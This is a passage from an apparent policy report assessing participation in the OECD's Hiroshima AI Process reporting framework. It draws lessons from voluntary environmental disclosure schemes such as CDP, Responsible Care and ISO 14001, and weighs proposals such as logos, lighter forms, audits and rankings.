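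The order contained no such penalty. The government used a separate power, and every other developer could see that it was willing to do so. On 2 July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government was negotiating the standards with companies. By the end of the month, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the framework was truly voluntary among the open questions. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not check which models it covered or what happened to a company that declined.

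A developer might join this scheme because it values the government's help in finding security flaws, or because it fears losing weeks of sales, so participation should not be counted as evidence that companies like voluntary transparency. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions closer security collaboration as a benefit, but also warns companies to expect more probing questions about their models, training data and test results. It adds that a voluntary scheme can leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. After June, declining probably looked riskier than it had when the president signed the order.

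Japan's telecoms companies are in a similar, milder position because they depend on the communications ministry for radio spectrum, but there is no evidence that the ministry has threatened anyone for not filing a report.

The American scheme also differs in that developers give officials confidential access to a model, while companies reporting under the Hiroshima process publish answers that competitors and journalists can read. Pressure that persuades a company to accept private testing might do little to make it publish more, and the company could argue that the government's tests make a public report unnecessary.

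### Why these cases do not isolate the effect of law

More of the leading developers have joined the EU code than the Hiroshima framework, but the legal benefit is only one difference between the two. The code covers models, requires less public disclosure and comes from a regulator that can impose fines. The Hiroshima framework is open to deployers, such as telephone companies and schools, which have no reason to sign a code for model providers. Any difference in total participation would therefore reflect who each scheme is for more than the effect of law.

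The effect of law is also hard to separate from other influences. The Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026, two months after the OECD launched version 2.0 and in the middle of its first reporting period. If European companies reported in September, they might have been reusing their legal paperwork, responding to the simpler form or keeping a pledge they had made in May. In the United States, the companies covered by California's law are also the ones that received White House invitations and the most attention from journalists.

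A better study would compare similar companies on either side of a legal threshold, before and after the law took effect. California's $500 million revenue threshold is one candidate. Only developers above it have to publish a safety framework, so researchers could compare the Hiroshima reporting of developers just above and just below it to see whether the duty encourages voluntary reports or replaces them. But very few companies train models large enough for the law to cover, and fewer still have revenue near $500 million.

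New York's law will not help much either. Most of the developers it covers already have to publish similar documents in California, so their workload will barely change when the law takes effect in January.

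## What voluntary schemes in other industries achieved

Voluntary environmental schemes have existed for decades, and since 1987 American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belong to one. Researchers can therefore compare what members and non-members did, which nobody can yet do for AI. Their studies suggest that pressure from shareholders, customers and governments gets companies to join, but that joining often changes little unless someone outside the company checks.

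All of these studies have to account for selection effects. A scheme can look more effective than it is if clean companies join because they already meet the standard, or less effective if dirty companies join because they need the good publicity.

### A reputation that members share

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), the political scientists Potoski and Prakash describe voluntary schemes as clubs. Members pay for something that benefits the public, such as cleaner production, and in return they can use the club's good name. Members can share the name without using it up, and the club can stop outsiders from claiming it. If a company cleaned up its factories without joining a club, customers, neighbours and regulators would find it hard to notice.

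On this theory, a scheme is useful only if the good reputation it gives companies leads them to do more than they would have done anyway. A factory that can save money by wasting less solvent, for example, has a reason to do so without joining a scheme.

Sharing a name also tempts members to cheat. Suppose ten companies each spend 10 on precautions, and the club's name is worth 20 to each of them while all ten are careful. If the name loses value in proportion to the share of careless members, a company that stops spending saves 10 but lowers the name's value by only 2 for itself and for each of the other nine. All ten face the same temptation, and if they all give in, the name is worthless. The temptation grows with the size of the club. A company that cheats would lose only 0.2 in a club of a hundred, but in a club of two it would lose 10 and gain nothing by cheating.

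Audits can remove the incentive to cheat. A careful member of the club of ten ends up with 10, and an undetected cheat with 18. If an auditor catches and expels cheats half the time, a cheat ends up with only 9 on average.

But audits make membership more expensive, so a strict club may stay small. *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash) describes this conflict between attracting members and upholding standards in schemes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If every company joins a club, however, membership doesn't distinguish any of them. *Green Clubs* (Van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) models the tension between this crowding and free-riding. The Hiroshima framework, with 44 organisations, is far from crowded.

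### Pressure from shareholders and governments

The nearest climate equivalent to the Hiroshima framework is CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, a London nonprofit. Each year it asks large companies, on behalf of institutional investors such as pension funds, about their emissions, the risks they face from climate change and what they are doing about them. Companies may decline to answer.

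Dow Chemical, Exxon Mobil and Monsanto were among the companies that shared data with CDP after receiving environmental resolutions from shareholders between 2004 and 2006, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Shareholders Nudge Companies*. Reid and Toffel (2009), in *Responding to public and private politics*, found that a company was more likely to disclose its climate strategy if shareholders had filed resolutions against it or others in its industry. Threats of state regulation had a similar effect, even when the regulation was aimed at a different industry.

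Activists might have chosen companies that were about to disclose anyway. The effect on other companies in the industry, which activists had not chosen, makes this less likely. But a scandal could have prompted both the resolutions and the disclosures.

*Shareholder Activism and Firms' Voluntary Disclosure of Climate Change Risks* (Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan, 2019) dealt with this problem more directly. It followed 265 large American companies between 2010 and 2016, giving 1,110 yearly observations, and counted how many of three kinds of climate risk (regulatory, physical and other) each company described to CDP. Every company had received at least one shareholder proposal on a social or environmental subject.

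The researchers compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as a more open culture. They also separately analyzed waves of proposals, in which one shareholder sent the same proposal to at least five companies in a season. A shareholder who writes to most of the companies it owns shares in is less likely to have picked one because it was about to agree. The results held in both analyses.

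Each environmental shareholder proposal led to about 0.1 more kinds of risk being disclosed the next year, an increase of 4.6% to 4.7% on the average of 2.2. The effect only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. It is a little surprising that there is any effect, since most such proposals lose the vote. Proposals from institutional investors had the largest effect, particularly those from investors that hold shares for a long time.

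Flammer and colleagues measured what companies wrote rather than their emissions. In *The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy*, Matsusaka, Ozbas and colleagues (2026) studied how companies acted after an unexpected change in the guidelines of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, let shareholders bring more climate proposals to a vote. Companies didn't choose the change, so the study avoids much of the selection problem. High emitters talked more with the sponsors of proposals and other interested groups, but there was no evidence that they cut emissions, pledged to cut them or invested more in clean technology.

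Their share prices also fell by 1.6% relative to what the researchers would have expected. Flammer and colleagues, by contrast, had found that companies were worth more after they disclosed in response to activism. Investors may like information about a company but dislike a rule that exposes it to more campaigns, so both findings can be true. Shareholder pressure seems more effective at getting companies to publish documents than at changing what they do.

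One theory holds that companies volunteer most when a law is likely but not certain. The economist Lily Hsueh found a case that fits it when she tracked the largest listed companies in the world and in America from 2011 to 2020. The Clean Power Plan would have set federal limits on power plant emissions, but it never took effect. While the plan was still a threat, American companies were close to 10% more likely to answer CDP than foreign companies that faced no similar pressure (ASU News, *Contrary to popular belief, corporations often proactively address climate issues*, 2025).

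Comparing American companies with foreign ones controls for worldwide trends, such as the attention the Paris climate agreement attracted, but not for everything else that was happening in America. Hsueh also found that American companies with a senior executive responsible for climate risk had over 50% higher odds of answering, and that companies that answered reduced their emissions intensity on average. Selection could easily explain much of both results, because a company that appoints a climate executive probably already cares about the subject.

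Local politics may matter as well. Hoover and Fafatas, in *Political environment and voluntary disclosure in the U.S*, found that large companies headquartered in more Democratic states were more likely to disclose to CDP. Public expectations at home could similarly explain the clusters of Japanese and French companies among Hiroshima reporters.

Despite this pressure, participation seems to have levelled off at about two thirds of S&P 500 companies. Flammer and colleagues report that 67% disclosed at least something to CDP in 2016, and Hsueh reports that close to two thirds made voluntary climate disclosures in 2023. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, but they show no sign of growth over those seven years.

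### When the request comes from a customer

CDP also runs a programme in which large buyers ask their suppliers for climate data. In 2008, 19 buyers asked 2,318 suppliers, and 634 (27%) answered, according to CDP's *The power of supply chains to change the world* (2019). By 2019, 125 buyers were sending over 13,000 requests, and almost 7,000 companies responded. Some suppliers probably received several requests, so the share of suppliers that answered may have been higher than 7,000 out of 13,000.

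A customer's request is a strong reason for a company to disclose data, but many still don't. CDP (2016) reported that half of the suppliers invited to share climate and water data had not done so.

Jira and Toffel (2013), in *Engaging Supply Chains in Climate Change*, used data from this programme, covering thousands of suppliers in 49 countries, to find out which ones answer. Suppliers were more willing when:

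- more of their buyers asked
- the buyers seemed committed to using the answers
- the supplier's industry was more profitable
- the supplier's country regulated greenhouse gases

The same things made suppliers give fuller answers and agree to publish them.

Every supplier in the data had received a request, so those that didn't answer had all been told about the questionnaire. A company missing from the Hiroshima list, by contrast, may have refused or may never have heard of the scheme. However, buyers did not send their requests at random, and a supplier with many requests may have answered because it was larger and more used to paperwork.

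The finding about commitment is probably the most relevant to AI. A supplier has little reason to write answers if it suspects the customer won't read them. So far, there is no public example of a customer using a Hiroshima report to choose a supplier.

More than 23,000 companies disclosed through CDP in 2023, and CDP's *Strengthening the chain* draws on more than 340 major buyers in the supplier programme. CDP reported in 2019 that four times as many companies in Latin America disclosed for customers as for investors.

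### Responsible Care, a scheme without sanctions

The American chemical industry had a bad reputation in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careless companies also harmed the reputations of careful ones. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on members only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe.

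The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each year a company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. No outsider had to check it. The association could expel members but had expelled none for failing to meet the requirements by the time King and Lenox evaluated the scheme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

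King and Lenox used data on 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The emissions figures came from the EPA's public register of toxic releases. A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of methanol, so they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then predicted each factory's emissions from its size and the kind of chemicals it made, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

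The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, as expected, because such companies depended most on the industry's reputation. The researchers measured how well known a company was by asking business students which names they recognised. But members also tended to pollute more than similar companies, and heavier polluters had the most to gain from a respectable name.

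After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, even after King and Lenox allowed for size, fame and how dirty each company was to begin with. To account for differences they could not measure, they also compared each company only with itself, and the scheme's effect was then too small to distinguish from chance. This comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, when membership grew only from 130 to 160, so it could have missed a modest effect.

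The evidence against a benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence of harm. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, or already made the easy improvements. But these data show little if any sign that the scheme made its members cleaner.

Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that non-members may have sped up because the scheme turned the attention of campaigners and neighbours towards them. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by almost half over the period, so an observer who looked only at members could have credited the scheme with their progress. To tell whether an AI reporting scheme caused its members' progress, evaluators will need to know what comparable non-members did in the same years.

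King and Lenox contrast the scheme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to police their own safety. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considered it highly successful. The institute had fewer members, they competed less with each other, and it had the backing of a government regulator. It twice passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

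The chemical industry later changed its scheme. In 2002, responding to King and Lenox's work, an industry representative told Duke University's student newspaper that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new mandatory security programme required outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). King has since written, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal report credited the research with helping the scheme fulfil its promise. The results from 1987 to 1996 therefore reflect self-assessment without sanctions, and may not describe Responsible Care as it works today.

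### Does certification work better?

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effect on the environment. A factory has to review its practices, make a plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on pollution. A factory may declare that it complies, but the standard's publisher strongly encourages an outside audit, and certified factories need a new audit every year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per factory when Potoski and Prakash studied it.

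The study covered 3,709 American factories, 151 of which had a certificate by the end of 2001. It measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each factory spent in breach of clean air rules. Government inspectors decided what counted as a breach, so a factory couldn't improve its result by writing a better report.

Certified factories spent 11.4% of the time in breach and the others 12.5%, a difference of only four days a year. But factories with middling records were the most likely to seek a certificate, while those that always or never complied were the least likely, so the simple comparison could mislead.

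Potoski and Prakash corrected for selection in two steps. They first estimated how likely each factory was to seek a certificate, given its size, past breaches, inspections, emissions and neighbourhood. They then estimated its later breaches, adjusting for unmeasured traits that might affect both its decision to seek a certificate and its breaches. They estimated that certification reduced the time a factory spent in breach by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

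Most of the 25 days therefore comes from the statistical adjustments. If the estimate is right, the certified factories would have spent almost a fifth of the time in breach without their certificates, far more than the average factory did. This is possible, but the estimate depends on assumptions that are hard to check. One is that a factory's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to seek a certificate. The paper defends this on the grounds that the rules mostly concern equipment and record-keeping rather than the amount emitted. But a factory that emits more may also have more equipment that can fail. Including emissions directly in the second step did not change the result much, but the estimate then relies on an assumption about how the unmeasured traits are distributed.

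Even if the effect is smaller than 25 days, the study gives some reason to prefer audited schemes. It suggests that the management system may prevent accidental breaches and the audit may discourage deliberate ones. The study could not test these two explanations separately, and it had no data on which other voluntary schemes the factories had joined.

Results for other schemes vary just as much. Potoski and Prakash cite a 1999 study by Khanna and Damon of the EPA's 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut releases of certain toxic chemicals. Releases fell significantly after companies joined. But electric utilities that promised the government they would reduce their greenhouse gas emissions cut carbon dioxide no more than utilities that made no such promise.

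Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective*, combined 103 studies of 23 schemes to see why some work and others don't. They found that schemes with more rigorous internal rules did more to improve their members' environmental and financial performance. A smaller meta-analysis by Darnall and Sides (2008) had found no overall advantage for participants, perhaps because it averaged strict schemes with lax ones.

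Flaws in individual studies carry over into a meta-analysis that combines them. Strict schemes may also attract companies that already planned to improve, so part of the schemes' apparent success may be a selection effect. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification*, for example, found 37 relevant studies of certified goods and services, but only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and only six of those 14 found a benefit.

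In *Motivating Without Mandates* (2016), a review of voluntary environmental programmes, Coglianese and Nash conclude that measurable effects are generally small, and that the best programmes depend on pressure from communities and the threat of regulation. King similarly found that effective industry schemes rely on campaigners or governments to discipline members, and often use third parties to check compliance.

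### How far the results apply to AI

The Hiroshima framework has more in common with the early version of Responsible Care than with ISO 14001.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | ISO 14001 | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a member has to do | Apply six codes of practice | Set up a management system | Answer a questionnaire |
| Who checks the substance | The company | Usually an outside auditor | The company |
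| Who signs | The chief executive | The auditor, if there is one | Nobody has to |
| What the public can read | Little about a company's own progress | A certificate | The full answers |

The Hiroshima framework has the weakest formal requirements of the three, since a company can report without adopting any practices. Its advantage is that the answers are public, whereas the chemical companies sent their self-assessments to their own trade association. According to club theory, publishing the answers helps only if someone checks them for mistakes and members lose something when a mistake is found.

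King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care because every large factory had to report its emissions in pounds. AI risk management has no such unit. But pollution isn't simple to measure either. King and Lenox's toxicity weights had a correlation of only 0.43 with another set that the EPA was developing.

ISO 14001 also shows that a scheme about management can have a measurable result. Potoski and Prakash counted breaches, which inspectors recorded for all factories, rather than scoring the quality of management systems. The closest AI equivalent would be a count of incidents, but serious incidents are rare. King and Lenox rejected chemical accidents as a measure for the same reason. Companies that monitor their models closely will also find more incidents, so a count could make the most careful companies look the worst.

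A few companies build the most advanced AI models, while an enormous number use AI. The example of the club suggests that self-policing should be easier for the developers, because each has a large effect on the industry's reputation and would notice if another stopped taking part. They resemble the nuclear companies in that respect, but they compete much harder with each other, and the OECD has no regulator to call on when a report is false.

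It is also unclear how much AI developers share a reputation. Customers choose between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by name, whereas few people in the 1980s could tell one chemical company from another. A well-known developer may prefer to build its own reputation for safety rather than contribute to a shared one. King and Lenox found that well-known, specialised companies were the most likely to join, but xAI and Mistral fit that description and neither has filed a Hiroshima report.

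The companies that use AI are more like the factories that sought ISO 14001 certificates. They number in the thousands, most are little known, and one careless member would barely damage the scheme's reputation, so they are more tempted to cheat. They are also numerous enough for a proper statistical study, which will never be possible with a dozen frontier developers.

A chemical plant can run for years with the same equipment. King and Lenox note that its emissions may stay flat for several years before and after a new process reduces them. A yearly audit suits that pace. An AI company may replace its main model two or three times between one Hiroshima report and the next, so a description of how it tested a particular model goes out of date much faster than a description of a chimney scrubber.

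Other parts of a report should stay accurate for longer, because a company need not change who can withdraw a faulty product, or whom it tells about an incident, with each new model. The environmental evidence is therefore more relevant to how an AI company organises itself than to how safe its latest product is.

Investors and buyers organised to demand climate disclosure. In a survey of 439 institutional investors cited by Flammer and colleagues, a majority considered reporting on climate risk as important as financial reporting. AI investors have no common disclosure framework, and the Hiroshima process has no equivalent to the hundreds of buyers that ask their suppliers to disclose through CDP.

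CDP also asks each company by name. A company that ignores the questionnaire is refusing its own investors or customers, who know it has refused, so its silence is much harder to explain innocently than silence under the Hiroshima framework. CDP's participation rates of a half to two thirds are therefore rates among companies that were asked directly, often by someone they depended on for money. An open invitation from the OECD is a much weaker request, and little in the climate record suggests that it would achieve similar rates.

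## Proposals to raise participation

Most of the proposals for getting more companies to file Hiroshima reports come from Bogen and colleagues and from Ema and colleagues. Companies that reported in the first round suggested others to the OECD. The OECD has adopted several ideas that make the form easier to complete. There is no public sign that a government or large customer has adopted the ideas that would make a report more valuable to the company that files it.

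Governments can also act through the Friends Group, the countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process. On 16 March 2026 the group announced an action plan for the coming year (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026).

| Proposal | Made by | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in purchasing, partnerships and funding | Bogen and colleagues | No public example |
| A logo for participants | Ema and colleagues, first-round participants | A listing on the OECD's site |
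| Outreach to investors | Ema and colleagues, first-round participants | Not in the action plan |
| Recognition by civil society | Bogen and colleagues | One safety index counts reports |
| An annual summit in Hiroshima | Ema and colleagues | Not in the action plan |
| Telling companies how policymakers use reports | Bogen and colleagues | Not in the action plan |
| Questions by role | Bogen and colleagues, first-round participants | In version 2.0 |
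| A lighter version for small firms | Bogen and colleagues | Version 2.0 is one form for everyone |
| Model answers | Bogen and colleagues | The action plan has workshops instead |
| Reuse of evidence prepared for other rules | First-round participants | Partly in version 2.0; studies in the action plan |
| Wider eligibility | Bogen and colleagues | No change |
| Minimum expectations | Bogen and colleagues | More specific questions in version 2.0, but no minimum |
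| More numbers | Bogen and colleagues | Version 2.0 asks which metrics a company uses |
| Search filters | Bogen and colleagues | Partly on the OECD's site |
| A statement of what was audited | Bogen and colleagues | Version 2.0 asks about outside testing |
| Updates after major changes or incidents | Bogen and colleagues | Reports are still yearly |

### Rewards for reporting

**Contracts and funding.** Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large deployers count a "meaningful" Hiroshima report in a company's favour when they choose suppliers, partners or projects to fund. This would address the scheme's biggest weakness, which is that companies see little sign that customers care. There is some reason to expect it to work, because suppliers were more likely to answer CDP's climate questionnaire when more of their buyers asked them to and seemed committed to using the answers.

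Agencies that award research grants or subsidised computing time could ask applicants for a Hiroshima report. This could reach companies that public contracts don't, such as a ten-person start-up that may never bid for a ministry's business but may well apply for funding. The agencies already collect paperwork from applicants, so asking for a report would add little to their work. The start-up would have to do most of the work, and it might not report again once it had used the funding.

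Ema and colleagues propose letting participants use a Hiroshima logo under certain conditions. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) describes a "HAIP Brand" listing that has existed since the launch, but customers see it only if they visit the OECD's site. Many more customers would see a logo in a sales brochure.

Experiments on AI labels give mixed evidence on whether a logo for participating companies would impress customers. A logo would be cheap to design, but the OECD would have to stop companies using it after their reports lapsed. A careless company could also earn the logo as easily as a careful one, yet some customers would take it for a mark of approval, however carefully the OECD worded the disclaimer.

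**Investors.** Ema and colleagues also propose information sessions at events for shareholders and institutional investors. They point out that the growth of ESG investing, which takes account of companies' environmental, social and governance records, did a lot to make companies take social responsibility seriously.

The climate studies partly support this. Shareholder proposals increased disclosure by only about 5% each, and they were formal demands on particular companies. A conference presentation would put much less pressure on companies. It would cost little, but it probably wouldn't achieve much unless some investors then asked the companies they invest in for reports.

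**Civil society.** Bogen and colleagues also propose that civil society groups recognise companies that report well and have robust governance. The Future of Life Institute's safety index already gives companies credit for a Hiroshima report, but only for filing it. To vouch for a company's governance, a group would need evidence from outside the report, and it would risk its own reputation if the company later had a scandal.

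In the action plan, CAIDP offers to publicise the Hiroshima process through a web page, a webinar and a newsletter with 77,000 subscribers. That could make more people aware of the scheme, but it does not single out companies for reporting well.

Ema and colleagues suggest an annual "HAIP Summit" in Hiroshima, where participants would present their latest work. The Friends Group already holds similar meetings. Its March 2026 meeting in Tokyo drew 190 people and included 32 of the companies and other organisations that support the process, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

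Most people who travel to a summit already know about the scheme, so summits seem better suited to keeping companies that already report than to finding new ones. The framework's first launch in Paris brought in no French organisations. Allowing only companies with an up-to-date report to speak might help, since it would give busy departments a deadline, but a summit would still be an expensive way to get a few more reports.

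**Governments could show companies that they read the reports.** Bogen and colleagues think developers would benefit from knowing whether and how policymakers use their answers. This matters most to companies that report to influence regulation. According to CAIDP, G7 ministers asked the OECD in December 2025 to make the reports easier to understand and noted the interest in their "continued uptake". But companies can't learn from either statement what happened to their answers.

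A ministry could publish a short list of answers from companies' reports that led to changes in a guideline or a draft law. This would take very little work if officials already use the reports. If officials don't use them, companies that write their reports for governments have less reason to report than they think.

### Making reports cheaper to write

Version 2.0 already sorts questions by role, and its tick-boxes provide the structured answers that first-round participants requested. It is hard to tell how much these changes have helped, because many of the new reporters probably joined as a result of recruitment in France.

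**A lighter form.** Bogen and colleagues propose a separate "HAIP-lite" for organisations with limited capacity, so that the OECD could keep its expectations for everyone else. The record of pledges supports the idea, since 30 of the organisations that promised a first report in May 2026 had not filed one by the end of November.

The OECD would have to decide which companies may use the short form, because many large companies would choose it if they could. A limit of 50 employees would be simple, but a small laboratory can build a powerful model, so the rule should also depend on what the company does.

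The OECD could test a short form on those 30 organisations by offering it to 15 of them, chosen at random, and sending the other 15 a reminder about the full form. With such small groups, only a large difference would be convincing, such as ten reports from the first group and three from the second. However, a much smaller difference might not justify running two forms.

**Example answers.** Bogen and colleagues also suggest short examples of good answers on each topic. These would help with a common complaint, that companies could not tell how much detail to give. Ema and colleagues planned similar guidance for each type of reader, along with a glossary. Version 2.0 partly does this by defining terms such as "red teaming" in its notes.

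Example answers take little effort to write, but they also help companies that have nothing to report. A company that does no red-teaming can use a good sample answer about it as a template. The OECD could limit the problem by choosing examples that include details each company must supply itself, such as the name of the outside tester, the date of the test and a link to the results.

One proposal is to help companies use the same evidence for more than one framework. CeSIA's comparison of version 2.0 with the EU rules shows companies which existing documents they can reuse. The action plan includes more comparisons of the Hiroshima process with other frameworks, led by Japan's communications ministry, Singapore's media and technology regulator and the Korean preparatory school Fayston. Singapore also wants to map the code of conduct onto a guide used in Southeast Asia.

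At present, though, a Hiroshima report does not satisfy any other framework. In its OECD post, Salesforce describes a mid-sized logistics company that uses AI agents for customs work and faces different rules in every market. Another comparison table would help such a company a little, but the company would save far more time if regulators or customers accepted its Hiroshima answers in place of their own forms. They are unlikely to do so while nobody checks the answers.

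Salesforce compares the framework to the data security standard for payment cards, which let small shops take cards around the world without large compliance departments. But shops follow that standard because banks and card companies write it into their contracts, so the comparison is a better argument for having customers require reports than for a voluntary scheme.

**Wider eligibility.** Bogen and colleagues propose opening the scheme to companies from every country in the Friends Group, which had grown to 66 countries and regions by March 2026. This would require very little of the OECD, but it may prefer governments to adopt its AI recommendation first.

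Opening the framework to companies from excluded countries probably wouldn't bring in many reports, since most eligible countries have produced none. But under the present rule, Thai officials may end up explaining a questionnaire that Thai companies cannot submit, because Thailand's foreign ministry is one of three bodies leading the action plan's workshops on the OECD's AI principles and the reporting framework.

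### What the action plan commits anyone to do

Most of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group's plan aims to spread knowledge. The OECD, Japan's communications ministry and Thailand's foreign ministry lead the workshops, and 13 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, NTT and Rakuten, lead seminars, roundtables and hands-on sessions on AI governance. Others share their experience on their websites. All of these activities are voluntary, and the plan sets no target for the number of reports.

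An annex describes 20 members' projects, but only two descriptions name the reporting framework. Anthropic says it uses the framework to report on its safety policy, and Fayston plans to compare the questionnaire with the way schools govern themselves. Several other entries describe things companies were already doing, such as KDDI's website on AI security.

Workshops could help, because many businesses have never heard of the scheme or think it is only for developers of large models. Sessions where companies get help drafting their answers would also save staff time. Nobody has published figures on how many workshop participants go on to report. The OECD could find out by asking on the form how each organisation heard of the scheme.

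### Making reports more informative

Some proposals would make reports more useful to readers, though perhaps harder to write. This could raise participation indirectly, since customers have little reason to reward companies for uninformative reports. But Bogen and colleagues recognise that asking for too much detail may put companies off, especially small ones.

Their main suggestion is to set minimum expectations for answers, or to ask follow-up questions where the first answers were vague. On risk, for example, a company might explain how it decides which risks matter most, whether its safety team is independent of the people selling the product, who can decide in high-risk cases, and what the board oversees. The OECD took up part of this in version 2.0 by asking who decides to release a system, what evidence they need, and who has to sign off. But it still checks only that a company has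 answered.

To enforce a minimum, somebody would have to read the reports. Comparing 35 reports with a one-page list would take about a week, at an hour per report. That is manageable now, but would not be if thousands of companies joined. The reviewer could confirm that an answer named a decision-maker, but not that this person had the power to stop a release.

Bogen and colleagues also want more quantitative measures. Version 2.0 has a field after many questions where companies can name the tools and metrics they use, but a company can name a benchmark without publishing its score. Companies that do publish scores can pick the tests on which they do best. It might be better to begin with numbers that do not depend on a common test, such as how many days a company takes to fix a reported flaw, or how many releases it delayed last year for safety reasons.

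**Search filters.** Readers can browse the OECD's collection by keyword, country or reporting period. Bogen and colleagues would add filters for the type and size of organisation and for particular questions, so that a bank, for example, could quickly find how similar firms handle incidents. Version 2.0 already asks for a company's role and, optionally, its size, so the OECD has most of the data, and this proposal would be one of the easiest to carry out.

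Filters would probably help readers more than they would raise participation, because a company can study its competitors' reports without filing its own. The OECD could give companies a reason to file by sending those that do a private comparison with similar organisations.

**Audits.** Bogen and colleagues propose that companies state which parts of a report an outsider audited, who did it, when, and what they found. Ema and colleagues think audits might work better outside the Hiroshima framework. A company could follow both suggestions by hiring an auditor for another purpose and mentioning the result in its report.

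The question about audits would add almost no work, because a company with no audit could write "none". It would also remove some ambiguity, because readers could no longer suppose that a company had an audit and forgot to mention it. Version 2.0 asks whether outsiders carried out red-teaming and whether a national AI safety institute took part. Those questions are useful, but testing a model is different from checking whether a company's report about itself is true.

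**Updates.** AI companies change their products much more often than once a year. Bogen and colleagues suggest tying updates to major events, such as a large jump in capability, a new use or a serious incident, instead of a fixed schedule. This would make reports more current, but the company would decide what counted as major, and its lawyers might be reluctant to publish anything just after an incident. Without a yearly deadline, readers also couldn't tell whether a two-year-old report meant that nothing had changed or that the company had lost interest. Keeping the yearly report and adding a short notice after each major event would avoid that uncertainty but would take more work.

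First-round participants told the OECD that the questionnaire should change every year to keep up with new risks, while Bogen and colleagues prefer a stable core with parts that the OECD can replace. The stable core seems better, because every rewritten question makes it harder to compare a company's answers from year to year and requires companies that want to renew to write a new answer.

Two other ideas would mainly make reports easier to navigate. Ema and colleagues want each company to state at the start whom it is writing for, and Bogen and colleagues suggest a plain summary with technical annexes. They would also encourage companies to separate current practices from plans, and to explain how their governance has changed over time. Those explanations could provide some of the missing evidence on whether reporting changes anything inside a company.

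### Should anyone rank the reports?

At the Tokyo meeting in June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. The researchers then agreed with the objectors, arguing that simple scores could weaken companies' incentive to take part and that a fair evaluation has to allow for differences between industries and cultures. They thought a company that reports should get credit for being open.

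They also warned audit firms, rating agencies and journalists about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Companies would work on improving their scores instead of their transparency. First-round participants told the OECD that a ranking could also penalise companies for honesty.

One argument for making companies easier to compare is that reporting can build a company's reputation. Bogen and colleagues argue that companies seeking this benefit have less reason to take part if outsiders can't see that their practices are stronger than their competitors'. Early reporters may get some credit just for taking part, but that credit fades as others join. In its OECD post, Salesforce hopes that public reports will inspire a "race to the top", which is hard to achieve if outsiders can't tell which companies are ahead. Even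 Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025), which stresses that reporting is up to each organisation, welcomes being able to compare companies' risk measures.

Many people at the meeting worked for companies that a ranking would have covered, which may explain some of the objections. But the objectors have a good point about scores based on unchecked answers. Suppose a ranking gives one point for each of 20 practices that a company claims to follow. A careful company that follows 12 and claims 12 would rank below a careless one that follows five and claims 15. The careful company then has a reason to claim more the next year.

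The worry about honesty depends more on how the score works. A ranking could give full marks for a practice that an outsider had confirmed, some marks for a clear "no", and none for a vague answer or an unexplained link. Under this system, KDDI would have earned some marks for admitting that it had no programme to reward people who report flaws. Such a score would measure candour as well as safety, and its name should make that clear.

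Ranking the Hiroshima reports could drive companies away. Scored indexes still get some companies to cooperate, but they also grade companies that refuse, so a company cannot avoid a bad score by staying silent. A ranking of Hiroshima reports alone would cover only volunteers, and the lowest-ranked company could get off the list by not renewing. The next-lowest company would then have the same incentive to leave. If the lowest fifth left each year and nobody replaced them, the number of participants would fall from 35 to about 18 in three years.

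An official ranking of reporters therefore looks like a bad idea while nobody checks the answers. That objection doesn't apply to comparing companies practice by practice. A table showing which companies reward outsiders for finding flaws, with a link to each programme, gives customers something they can check without implying a measure of overall safety. Bogen and colleagues ask for this sort of comparison rather than a league table, so their position is closer to that of the Tokyo researchers than the argument over ranking suggests.

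The OECD can't prevent rankings, because the reports are public. A journalist could use a language model to score all the reports in an afternoon. Good official comparison tables would at least give people a better basis for ranking companies than the length of their reports.

### One purchasing rule in three versions

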